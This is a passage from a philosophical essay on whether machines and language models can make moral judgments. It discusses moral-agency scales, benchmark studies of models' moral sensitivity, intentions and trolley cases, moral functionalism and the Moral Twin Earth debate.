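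Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen are more interested in how far engineers can get towards moral agency. Yale Scientific describes Wallach's scale, which rates a technology on its autonomy (what it has the power to do) and its ethical sensitivity (what information it can use to make decisions). A hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace. Wallach and Allen call a machine *operationally* moral if its designers decided in advance how it should behave in situations they foresaw, and *functionally* moral if it can assess some morally relevant features for itself. They think even an autopilot has a little functional morality, so a machine can count as functionally moral long before it makes anything resembling a moral judgment.

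Matthew Brophy's *Black Box Deployed* has the longest list, with ten criteria for language models in morally sensitive jobs such as driving a public bus.

| Criterion | What the system has to do | Nearest of the four capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Keep its outputs within the range of defensible human responses | None |
| Context sensitivity | Pick out and respond to the relevant details of a situation | Suffering, perspectives |
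| Normative integrity | Hold to a coherent set of values across situations | Contradiction |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own uncertainty | Perspectives |
| Systemic resilience | Keep behaving well under attack or stress | None |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds to rely on it | None |
| Corrigibility | Accept correction and retraining | Contradiction, in part |
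| Partial transparency | Give people a usable account of its decisions | None |
| Functional autonomy | Handle complex moral tasks without constant supervision | None |
| Moral imagination | Respond well to new dilemmas and criticise flawed norms | Perspectives, contradiction |

Corrigibility is less similar to the capacity to revise beliefs than it appears. A corrigible system changes when the people in charge correct it, whether or not they give it a good reason. That is desirable in a bus, but a judge who did the same would be giving in to pressure. Moral imagination is closer to revising beliefs. Brophy gives the example of a system trained on texts from the slave-owning American South, which might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape. He hopes a better system could overcome its training and approve.

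None of the ten criteria mentions self-interest, and suffering appears only indirectly, through examples such as minimising harm. That makes sense because Brophy's purpose is to decide what to deploy. He assumes these systems are not moral agents and accepts that they resemble an actor who portrays virtue without having it.

The lists differ mainly because they were made to answer different questions. A missing item shows that the four capacities are incomplete only if a judge could have all four and still fail to make moral judgments, or an important kind of moral judgment. Four possible omissions seem worth testing this way: noticing what matters, understanding intentions, going beyond rules, and being answerable to others.

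### Noticing what matters

A volunteer called Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The three young children are thin, wear threadbare clothes, and try to hug him. A train passes and dogs bark outside. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. Should he do anything more?

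The most important fact in this story may be that the children are thin, but it gets no more emphasis than the train. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) wrote cases like this because they think that in most tests the model doesn't have to notice what matters for itself. Writers of moral test cases usually leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words like "steal", and end with an explicit dilemma. Readers also expect a short story to mention only what matters.

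In the first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published cases. Each respondent listed up to five morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what further information would help. Then 590 raters compared pairs of answers, considering more than the verdicts. In the second experiment, 586 raters compared answers to 12 new cases, including Ethan's, and professional philosophers also took part. The table converts the results for identifying relevant features into the chance that a rater would prefer the model's answer to the ordinary person's.

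| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at weighting the features. No model did clearly worse than people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because models do well only after someone has picked out the relevant facts for them.

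The experiment gives that conclusion some support, but less than the reversal suggests. The scores are relative to the human answers, and different people answered in each experiment, so better human answers could explain some of the change. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each case, which is a higher standard than a typical person's answer. The philosophers did no better than anyone else, so either training in ethics doesn't help people notice what matters, or the raters couldn't tell when it had. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the new cases, which might have given it an advantage.

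In a follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about newer models. They generated 1,000 cases and asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history, or a short emotional story of the kind used in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). A model that identifies the morally relevant features should give much the same list with or without these distractions.

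To compare the lists, the researchers converted the features into vectors and measured how closely each feature matched its nearest counterpart in the other list. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for two unrelated cases averaged 0.61. A much smaller model, included as a check, often scored around 0.61 or below. The distractions changed how many features most models listed, but apparently not what the lists were about.

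However, those averages could hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists six features of Ethan's case, then leaves out the thin children when it is distracted. If the other five features match at 0.88 and the missing one has a nearest match of 0.60, the average is still 0.83. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes, and that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

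The two studies also tested different things. For the earlier study, the researchers removed morally loaded language, but for the follow-up they favoured cases whose wording scored highly for moral content. A model could be very good at ignoring a distraction and still miss a thin child whom nobody has described as neglected. The newer models may have improved, but the follow-up doesn't show that they would now do well on Ethan's visit.

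Noticing probably isn't a fifth capacity, though it matters a great deal for judging well. Detecting signs of suffering is the first step in representing it, and the other capacities need information too. If Ethan missed the children's condition but, as soon as a colleague pointed it out, judged that he had to act, he would be a poor observer who could still make moral judgments. A judge who could never notice anything without help would lack the part of each capacity that takes in information.

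### Intentions, means and side effects

A nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy put the wrong label on the bottle. Another nurse gives a patient the wrong drug out of spite. The patients suffer equally, and neither nurse gains anything. Most people would judge the two nurses very differently, even though the two cases are the same for everyone's welfare.

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that people work out such differences using a *moral grammar*. The comparison is with Noam Chomsky's account of language, in which speakers follow grammatical rules that they may be unable to state. On Mikhail's theory, a judge turns a description of events into a diagram of the action before reaching a verdict, roughly as follows:

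1. Put the events in order.
2. Work out which events cause which.
3. Mark the effects that are good or bad for someone. Harmful contact without consent counts as battery.
4. Assume that the agent is aiming at the good effect, unless there is evidence otherwise. Anything the plan relies on to get there is a means, and any other effect is a side effect.
5. Apply the rules. One forbids battery as a means. Another, a version of the doctrine of double effect, permits a harmful side effect if the good is great enough and there is no less harmful way to achieve it.

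Mikhail tested the theory with a pair of trolley cases. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards them. In the first case, the bystander is Ned, and the only thing on the loop that can stop the trolley is a heavy man, who will die when it hits him. In the second, the bystander is Oscar, and a heavy object on the loop will stop the trolley, but a man standing in front of it will die. The man has to be there for Ned's plan to work, but not for Oscar's.

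If each survivor has a welfare of 50 and the dead man 0, both cases have a total welfare of 250 and a minimum of 0. The cases are therefore equal whether we compare average welfare, compare the worst-off person (maximin), or imagine having an equal chance of being each person. But in a 2007 study by Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues, 56% of people thought Ned's action was permissible, and 72% thought Oscar's was.

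That difference is real but not large, and how much people respond to harm used as a means may depend on other details. In 2009 Joshua Greene and colleagues found that using harm as a means affected verdicts more when the agent applied his own muscular force to the victim, as in the footbridge case. This is a difficulty for a theory that explains verdicts mainly by the structure of the agent's plan.

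In some of the published cases from Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, a model doesn't have to do Mikhail's fourth step, working out the structure of the plan, because the wording already states it. One case describes a digital records system that makes some elderly patients uncomfortable "as a side effect" of faster access. Another describes a project that covers up murals "as a means" to remove graffiti.

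The four capacities don't seem to account for intentions on their own. Reasoning across perspectives includes predicting what people believe and want, so a judge with that capacity could discover that the second nurse was spiteful. But the procedures for weighing perspectives use this knowledge to work out what each person stands to gain or lose, and don't count the intention itself for or against an act. The man on Ned's track could complain that Ned *used* him, but imagining his position helps only a judge who already thinks that being used matters.

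So the account needs a modest addition, the capacity to represent intentions. A judge without it would see no difference between harm done by a spiteful nurse and harm done by a falling branch, and would have trouble identifying anyone as having done wrong. The distinction between means and side effects doesn't belong in the core, because a utilitarian who thinks Ned and Oscar acted equally well is still making a moral judgment, even though she disagrees with Mikhail's rules about what follows from the structure of the action.

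A judge can mostly be sensitive to rights without any further addition to the four capacities. If a nurse secretly reads an unconscious patient's diary and the patient never finds out, nobody suffers, but the patient presumably had an interest in keeping it private. A judge who represents interests of any kind and asks what the patient would have agreed to can object on his behalf. Some philosophers also think rights limit what we may do to one person to benefit many. That is a dispute about how to combine people's claims, and a judge can take either side.

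### Judgment beyond rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons cannot make the moral decisions that war requires. One of their arguments, which is close to Véliz's objection to rulebooks, is that if no list of rules can capture good moral judgment, a machine that can only follow a list can't have it.

The argument fits some older programs well. *Black Box Deployed* describes MedEthEx, which advised on medical cases by applying four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's choices, and justice. Users could trace the steps behind each recommendation, but the program was too rigid for cases its designers hadn't foreseen.

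Language models were trained by adjusting billions of numbers until their outputs improved, and nobody wrote down their moral rules. An opponent could say that a model still follows rules because it carries out an exact procedure. But the claim that morality can't be codified is about rules that someone with poor judgment could look up and apply, and nobody could use a model's parameters that way. If an exact description were enough to rule out judgment, a complete physical description of the brain would rule it out in people.

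Judging without rules is not an achievement by itself, since a coin toss doesn't follow rules either. People seem instead to recognise when a new case resembles an old one in the way that matters. Campbell and Kumar's account of consistency describes this process, which compares pairs of cases without needing a general principle. Judgment that goes beyond rules therefore reduces to recognising contradictions and noticing the relevant features.

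Purves and colleagues, quoted in Bernáth's *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* (2021), also argue that a machine cannot act for the right *reasons*. Acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire on one standard theory, and taking some consideration to be a reason on another. Purves and colleagues think a machine has none of these attitudes, so it cannot take a child's suffering as a reason to do anything. Bernáth replies that if beliefs and desires are just dispositions, as many philosophers hold, then a machine could have them in principle. He thinks the argument depends on being conscious of the child's suffering, which takes us back to the disagreement between Véliz and Semler.

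Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees with part of their conclusion. She argues that existing AI systems, including language models, have only minimal moral competence and cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states. But she thinks later systems could, in principle, be moral agents.

Acting for the right reasons is different from *judging* for the right reasons. A soldier in a just war might shoot only legitimate targets, but do so because he hates their ethnic group. He may judge correctly, and on the right grounds, which targets are legitimate. His fault is his vile motive, which concerns agency rather than judgment.

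The functional account already covers the reasons behind a judgment, since it requires the patient's pain to help produce the verdict on the clerk. This is stricter than *Black Box Deployed*, where Brophy accepts "sound confabulation", his term for an explanation that justifies a decision well even if it doesn't describe what led to it. Such an explanation may be good enough for a bus company, but a model that condemns the clerk because of the word "silent" and then writes a good justification about pain doesn't meet the functional account's requirement, because the pain didn't help produce the verdict.

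### Being answerable to others

If someone is standing on your foot, you can tell him that it hurts, which informs him of something bad. You can also *demand* that he get off. The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses this example to argue that morality essentially involves demands that people have the authority to make of one another. On his view, an act is wrong only if others could properly blame someone for doing it without an excuse.

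In 1962, P. F. Strawson put blame at the centre of responsibility. He pointed out that we respond to people with resentment, gratitude and indignation, and to our own conduct with guilt. We largely suspend these attitudes towards someone we have come to see as a problem to manage or treat. On this approach, to regard someone as responsible is to regard her as a proper target of such attitudes.

If Darwall is right, judging that the clerk's silence is wrong involves thinking that she has to answer for it. None of the four capacities includes this thought. A judge could represent the patient's pain, weigh everyone's position fairly, keep her views consistent and ignore her own interests, and still conclude only that the clerk's silence was regrettable, like bad weather. Holding people to account seems central to judging that an act is wrong. It would also help explain why a toothache is bad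 but not wrong, since nobody has to answer for it. Not every moral judgment requires it, because someone can judge that famine is bad without thinking that anyone is to blame.

A separate question is whether the judge must *herself* be answerable, and the best-known objection to machines concerns this question. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing or rewarding it, and that it is hard to see how we could punish a machine. Bernáth develops the point by arguing that blame aims to make a wrongdoer feel something painful, such as shame or guilt, which a being without consciousness can't feel.

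Bernáth supports this with an imaginary wrongdoer who admits that other people have good reason to be angry with her. She sees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but she feels nothing. He thinks we would wonder whether there was any point in blaming her, since telling her what was wrong with her action would have worked as well. Some consequentialists would disagree, because they think people are responsible if blaming them tends to have good effects. On that view, a model that behaves better after a reprimand might be responsible. In Mohammadi and Yavari's experiments, telling a model that it felt guilty sometimes changed its conduct much as guilt might.

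But the example also suggests that Bernáth's worry is about responsibility rather than judgment. His wrongdoer sees that she should have acted differently, so she has made a moral judgment about her own conduct, even if blaming her is pointless. Similarly, young children in Turiel's research judge that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, yet we don't hold a three-year-old fully responsible for hitting someone. Darwall might reply that we are teaching the child to answer for herself, which is true, but she can make moral judgments before she has learned to do so.

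Standing to blame is a separate issue. If the clerk has hidden errors of her own, her colleague can reasonably ask what right she has to criticise him for hiding one. She is badly placed to express her judgment as a demand, but it can still be a moral judgment, and she can still be right about him. For a judge, the useful part of guilt is recognising that her own act was wrong. The capacity to resist self-interest already covers this, because someone who condemned other people's acts but never her own would fail the test of even-handedness.

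Semler also distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, who can also be responsible for those actions. On this view, a machine could act wrongly even if nobody could be held responsible. If even acting wrongly doesn't require being responsible, there is little reason to think that making moral judgments does.

A machine that met every condition for moral agency might still be the wrong decision-maker in some cases. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines systems that have no consciousness but reason reliably about morality and act for moral reasons. She thinks we may still have reason to prefer a human in some relationships and for some kinds of responsibility, even though a human wouldn't necessarily decide any better. Her reasons are that the system would have no feelings and that, she assumes, others would not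 owe it the moral concern they owe a person.

Suppose software has left the patient in pain and must apologise to him. It could explain exactly what went wrong and arrange compensation, but he might reasonably want an apology from someone who can be sorry. This limits the roles the software can fill, but it does not show whether the software judged correctly that it had wronged him.

In her thesis, Semler also makes the stronger claim that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to existing systems, even if their outputs are accurate and reliable, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. The patient might disagree, since he would probably prefer an automatic alarm that always reported errors over a clerk who reported them only when it suited her. Semler could answer that people had already made the moral decision when they installed the alarm.

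## Whether a functional role settles what is right

A machine could have every capacity that moral judgment requires and still judge badly. Suppose a hospital's software applies the maximin rule to the clerk's case and concludes that she ought to stay silent, because reporting would make her the worst-off of the three people. Most of us would say she ought to report the error. On a functional account, the software and its critics can both be making moral judgments. But the account identifies those judgments by their causes and effects, which leaves open what they are about and whether anything makes one of them correct.

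### Defining moral words by their place in a theory

Moral functionalism is one theory of what moral words are about. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, begin with "folk morality", the moral beliefs and ways of reasoning that ordinary people share. It has three types of clause:

- *Input clauses* apply moral terms to things described in nonmoral terms, such as "inflicting suffering is bad".
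- *Internal role clauses* connect moral terms to one another, such as "doing what is best is always permissible".
- *Output clauses* connect moral beliefs to conduct. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Jackson and Pettit claim that moral terms get their meaning from these clauses. Their simplest argument is that this explains how philosophers argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism object that it sometimes permits punishing the innocent, that it demands the best act however great the sacrifice, and that nobody could live up to it. Each objection concerns one type of clause. In reply, utilitarians try to explain away the clash with common sense. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians succeeded every time, they would have nothing left to prove.

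That is a fair description of the debate, but it fits other theories too. Someone who thinks considered moral beliefs are only our best *evidence* about right and wrong would argue the same way.

Folk morality probably contains some inconsistencies and prejudices. Jackson and Pettit therefore define moral terms by "mature" folk morality, the theory people would reach after correcting these faults. They hope that people would converge on one such theory but admit that there might be several. If there were several, some moral disputes would only be about words.

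### An example with three platitudes

*Platitudes and Metaphysics* describes the general method. Philosophers collect widely accepted claims about a subject, adjust them, treat the result as specifying a role, and look for whatever fills it. A miniature moral theory might contain these three:

1. Leaving someone in avoidable pain is usually wrong.
2. Anyone who knowingly does something wrong is blameworthy.
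3. People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it.

The moral terms are "wrong" and "blameworthy", so we replace them with variables:

*There are properties x and y such that leaving someone in avoidable pain usually has x, anyone who knowingly does something that has x has y, and people who believe that an act has x tend to avoid it.*

An act is wrong if it has the property that takes the place of x. The definition contains no moral words, just as Lewis's definition of pain contains no mental ones.

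Next we need to find the property that fits the platitudes. "Happening on a Tuesday" fails the first one. "Producing less total welfare than another available act" fits much better. The clerk's silence has this property, because it produces 45 points of welfare and reporting would produce 70. But "breaking a rule that people would choose if they didn't know their own position" fits about as well. To decide between them we need more platitudes, such as "punishing an innocent person is wrong even when it does more good". This platitude counts against the welfare candidate unless utilitarians can persuade us to drop the platitude.

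Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, say that a moral term refers to the property that best fills its role, the "best deserver", provided that the property fills the role well enough. The fit doesn't have to be perfect, so folk morality can be wrong about some acts, and a person can reject parts of it and still be able to think about morality.

Nearly all philosophers accept that two acts alike in every nonmoral respect must be alike morally, and the definition also explains why. If "wrong" has a definition in nonmoral terms, the nonmoral facts settle which acts are wrong. G. E. Moore held instead that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define in other terms. His view makes it harder to explain why two things never differ only in goodness.

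Moral functionalism and the functional account of moral judgment are independent. A follower of Moore could agree that its role makes a state a moral judgment and still think that "good" refers to an indefinable property. Véliz could accept Jackson and Pettit's definition of "wrong" but insist that only a being that has felt pain can judge that an act is wrong.

### The permutation problem

The method works only if the platitudes still distinguish one term from another once we remove the words. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that they may not, using colours as an example. Two platitudes about red are that red things look red to normal people in daylight and that red is more similar to orange than to green. Without the colour words, these become "things with x look x to normal people in daylight" and "x is more similar to y than to z". Yellow fits that description as well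 as red does. Smith called this the permutation problem, because we can swap the colours around without making the platitudes false.

Moral terms could have the same problem if we mostly explain them using one another. Suppose the first platitude had been "cruel acts are usually wrong". "Cruel" is arguably a moral word too, so it needs its own variable:

*There are properties x, y and z such that acts with z usually have x, anyone who knowingly does something that has x has y, and people who believe that an act has x tend to avoid it.*

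This is true if z is cruelty, x is wrongness and y is blameworthiness, but also if z is extravagance, x is imprudence and y is foolishness. Extravagant acts are usually imprudent, anyone who knowingly acts imprudently is foolish, and people tend to avoid what they believe is imprudent. So the definition no longer distinguishes wrongness from imprudence.

Jackson and Pettit can reply that their input clauses connect moral terms to nonmoral facts. The original first platitude mentioned pain, and leaving *someone else* in pain isn't usually imprudent. This reply seems right, but it depends on having enough such clauses. Platitudes about pain and killing are easy to state in nonmoral words, but those about fairness, respect or dignity are much harder. A definition that relied mainly on pain would give utilitarians an advantage from the start.

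### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a compound other than H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to a different substance from ours. If we said "water is H₂O" and they said "water is not H₂O", both statements could be true and we would not be disagreeing.

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment to argue against philosophers such as Richard Boyd, who thought that moral terms refer to whatever natural properties regulate their use. People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to recommend actions and assign praise and blame. But suppose our use of these words depends on an act's consequences, while theirs depends on whether the act breaks certain rules. If we said it was right to push a man off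 a footbridge to save five people and they said it was wrong, we would seem to disagree, even though different properties regulate each group's use of the words.

Horgan and Timmons directed the argument at moral functionalism in 2009. It goes roughly like this:

1. If moral functionalism is true, "wrong" refers to whatever best fills its role in the speaker's own community's moral theory.
2. Two communities could use "wrong" in very similar ways but have theories different enough that different properties fill the role.
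3. If so, a person from one community who calls an act wrong and a person from the other who denies it could both be speaking truly, and would not really disagree.
4. But they do seem to disagree.
5. So moral functionalism is probably false.

They also call the view "objectionably human-centered", as Elliott and Isserow report. If human folk morality determines our moral concepts, a non-human population with a different moral theory would not have those concepts. A language model might avoid this problem because it learns moral words from human writing. But a machine that had developed a very different morality of its own would, on this view, lack our moral concepts, like the people of Moral Twin Earth.

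### Replies to Moral Twin Earth

*Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes critics who reject the fourth step and accept that the two communities don't disagree. Jorn Sonderholm has tried to show that our intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Rejecting the intuition that the communities disagree creates a serious problem, because utilitarians and their opponents on Earth also respond to different features of an act, and hardly anyone thinks they are only arguing about words.

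Other philosophers reply that both communities' words refer to the same higher-level property, such as meeting important human needs. One community meets these needs by attending to consequences and the other by following rules. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) compares them to two traditional diets, one based on potatoes and corn and the other on rice and fish, which can both provide good nutrition. But if both moralities met human needs equally well, two conflicting moral codes would be correct, which is very close to relativism. Some people might accept that result, but most realists would not, and to avoid it, defenders of this reply have to assume something controversial about human needs or ethics.

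Elliott and Isserow focus on the third step. They argue that people can really disagree even if their words differ in meaning and their statements are compatible. In one of their examples, two fighters will start their match the next time it rains. One sees storm clouds to the east and says that the match will begin soon. The other replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but the second fighter is clearly disagreeing with the first. Similarly, someone who says that giving to charity is obligatory probably believes that there are weighty reasons to give that have nothing to do with self-interest. A visitor who says that it isn't obligatory probably believes that there are no such reasons. If so, they disagree about whether those reasons exist, even if "obligatory" means something different to each of them.

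This reply shows that a difference in meaning does not by itself rule out disagreement. However, it depends on the two people sharing the concept of a reason, and an opponent could repeat the thought experiment with communities that use the word "reason" differently.

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, keeps the comparison with water. Just as we defer to the best science on whether two samples are both water, he thinks we defer to the best *moral* theory on whether two things are both good or both just. On this view, moral terms refer to "moral kinds", the categories that the best moral theory would recognise. Two communities mean the same thing by "good" if instances of goodness regulate both uses of the word in the right way, even if those instances have little in common scientifically. Followers of Rawls and utilitarians can therefore both be talking about justice, if their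 different criteria developed in response to examples of the same moral kind.

Sayre-McCord imagines a community that applies the word "justice" only to whatever fits its social rules, where neither the rules nor anything that fits them is even approximately just. He thinks these people are not talking about justice at all, although the word guides their actions. Our conflict with them would be one of attitude, because we care about justice and they don't.

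Moral kinds explain how people with very different beliefs can discuss the same thing. But the view has an odd consequence for hedonists, who think that pleasure is the only good. If something other than pleasure regulated the use of "good" on Twin Earth, hedonists would have to say that the people there were not talking about goodness. Sayre-McCord accepts this, and suggests that people who reject the consequence tend to reject hedonism too. But it would be more natural for a hedonist to say that those people are talking about goodness and are wrong about it. Another difficulty is that we can't be sure whether a community shares our moral terms until we know which moral theory is best.

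If Sayre-McCord is right, two judges could be in states with the same functional role and still be talking about different things. The hospital's software might use "ought" to guide its actions and criticise the clerk, but if nothing of moral significance regulated its use of the word, it would not mean by "ought" what we mean.

### What to say about a judge that disagrees

Philosophers who accept the functional account of the state can still disagree about moral truth. If they do, they will describe the disagreement differently when the software judges that the clerk ought to stay silent and we judge that she ought to report.

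| Theory | What the software's judgment is | What follows from the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A belief about a moral fact | At most one side is right, and it could be the software |
| Expressivism | An attitude in favour of her silence | The two attitudes conflict, and in calling the software mistaken we express our own |
| Error theory | A belief that an act has a property that nothing has | Both beliefs are false |

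Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism* defines realism as the view that the truth of a moral claim doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or feels about it. On this view, the software could be right even if every human being agreed that the clerk should report. How seriously we should take its verdict would depend on its reliability, which we could measure only by comparing its verdicts with ones we already trusted.

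A person can accept moral functionalism without being a moral realist. Jackson and Pettit hold that moral terms refer to properties if they refer to anything, but whether any act has those properties depends on whether something fills the roles well enough. Michael Smith likewise separates the analysis of everyday moral concepts from the question of whether anything falls under them.

In *The Unity of Moral Attitudes*, Shiller proposes that moral concepts function to influence action rather than to represent the world. This fits a functional account well, but Shiller discusses a difficulty with it. We also judge that some things are *not* wrong, wonder whether others are, and hope that we did the right thing, and none of these thoughts moves us to act the way judging that something is wrong does.

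Shiller suggests an answer using daydreams. A daydream about a horse needn't have any particular function. It is about a horse because it uses a concept whose function comes from other contexts, such as seeing horses and forming beliefs about them. Similarly, someone who wonders whether the clerk's silence was wrong uses a concept that gets its function from simple verdicts such as "that was wrong". If Shiller is right, a functional account shouldn't look for a separate role for every moral thought.

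An expressivist would therefore say that the software and its critics really are in conflict if the software's use of "ought" ever influences what it does. If it never does, the software is like the people of Amoralsville, who use our moral words without making moral judgments.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments are beliefs. Dines, in *Ethics Without Errors*, discusses a version of error theory in which all moral propositions are false or, on some formulations, neither true nor false. This view is compatible with the functional account of moral judgment, which counts mistaken judgments as judgments.

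Jackson and Pettit show how a moral functionalist could become an error theorist. Suppose we insist that rightness must be a property that nobody can believe an act has without wanting the act done. If there is no such property, nothing is right. They would rather relax the requirement, just as physicists kept the word "atom" but dropped indivisibility from its definition when someone split one. Jackson and Pettit also point out that J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, discussed practical questions in ethics in the second part of his 1977 book. They think this makes sense only if he assumed that something comes close enough to filling the moral roles.

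That reading of Mackie favors their view. He could have thought moral talk was useful even if it was all false, and Dines discusses a literature on what error theorists should do with such talk. The comparison with atoms also works only if the requirement we drop is not essential. Some people think moral demands must have authority over everyone, whatever they want. For them, a morality without that authority would be more like a witch without magic than an atom that can split.

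### Why anyone should heed a moral judgment

Suppose the clerk learns everything about her state. The patient's pain caused it, it conflicts with her excuses, and it inclines her to report the error. She could still ask why she should report it. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard calls this the *normative question*. She distinguishes explaining why people make moral judgments from justifying what morality requires of them. A justification has to satisfy the person who must make the sacrifice. If moral instincts evolved because they help preserve the species, that might explain why someone feels she ought to die for others, but learning this might not convince her that she should.

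Defenders of the functional account can reply that their theory was only meant to explain what moral judgment is, not to answer Korsgaard's question. A theory of belief can explain what makes a state the belief that it is raining without showing that it is raining. This is a good defence, but it also means we can't use the account to give machines moral authority. Even if the hospital's software makes genuine moral judgments, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do what it recommends.

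Jackson and Pettit can't rely on this reply so easily, because they are explaining what it is for an act to *be* wrong. They do explain why moral language is useful to people who live together and have to settle conflicts between their interests. Moral terms help by picking out properties that people can reason about and tend to promote or avoid. Jackson and Pettit compare these terms with money, which we can understand by asking what something would need to be like to develop as money did and do the same job. Their account gives a community a good reason to have moral terms, but the clerk could agree with all of it and point out that moral language will survive if she keeps quiet once.

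Some philosophers think the clerk's question is confused. In 1912, H. A. Prichard argued that it is a mistake to look for a further reason to do what we already see we ought to do. If the clerk is asking whether she *morally* should report, she has already answered her question. If she is asking whether reporting is good for her, the answer may be no, but that doesn't cancel her duty. Korsgaard would say the clerk can still ask what to do once she has considered both duty and self-interest. Korsgaard's own answer is the argument about valuing humanity, which the coherent Caligula would reject.

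A description of how a judgment works can still give us a reason to trust or distrust it. If the clerk learned that she condemned her silence only because her manager had frowned, she would have good reason to reconsider. If she learned that the verdict depended on the patient's pain, she might feel more confident, but only because she already thinks his pain is a reason to report. Similarly, if we learned that the software favours silence because it applies maximin, we could question its welfare figures or the rule itself.
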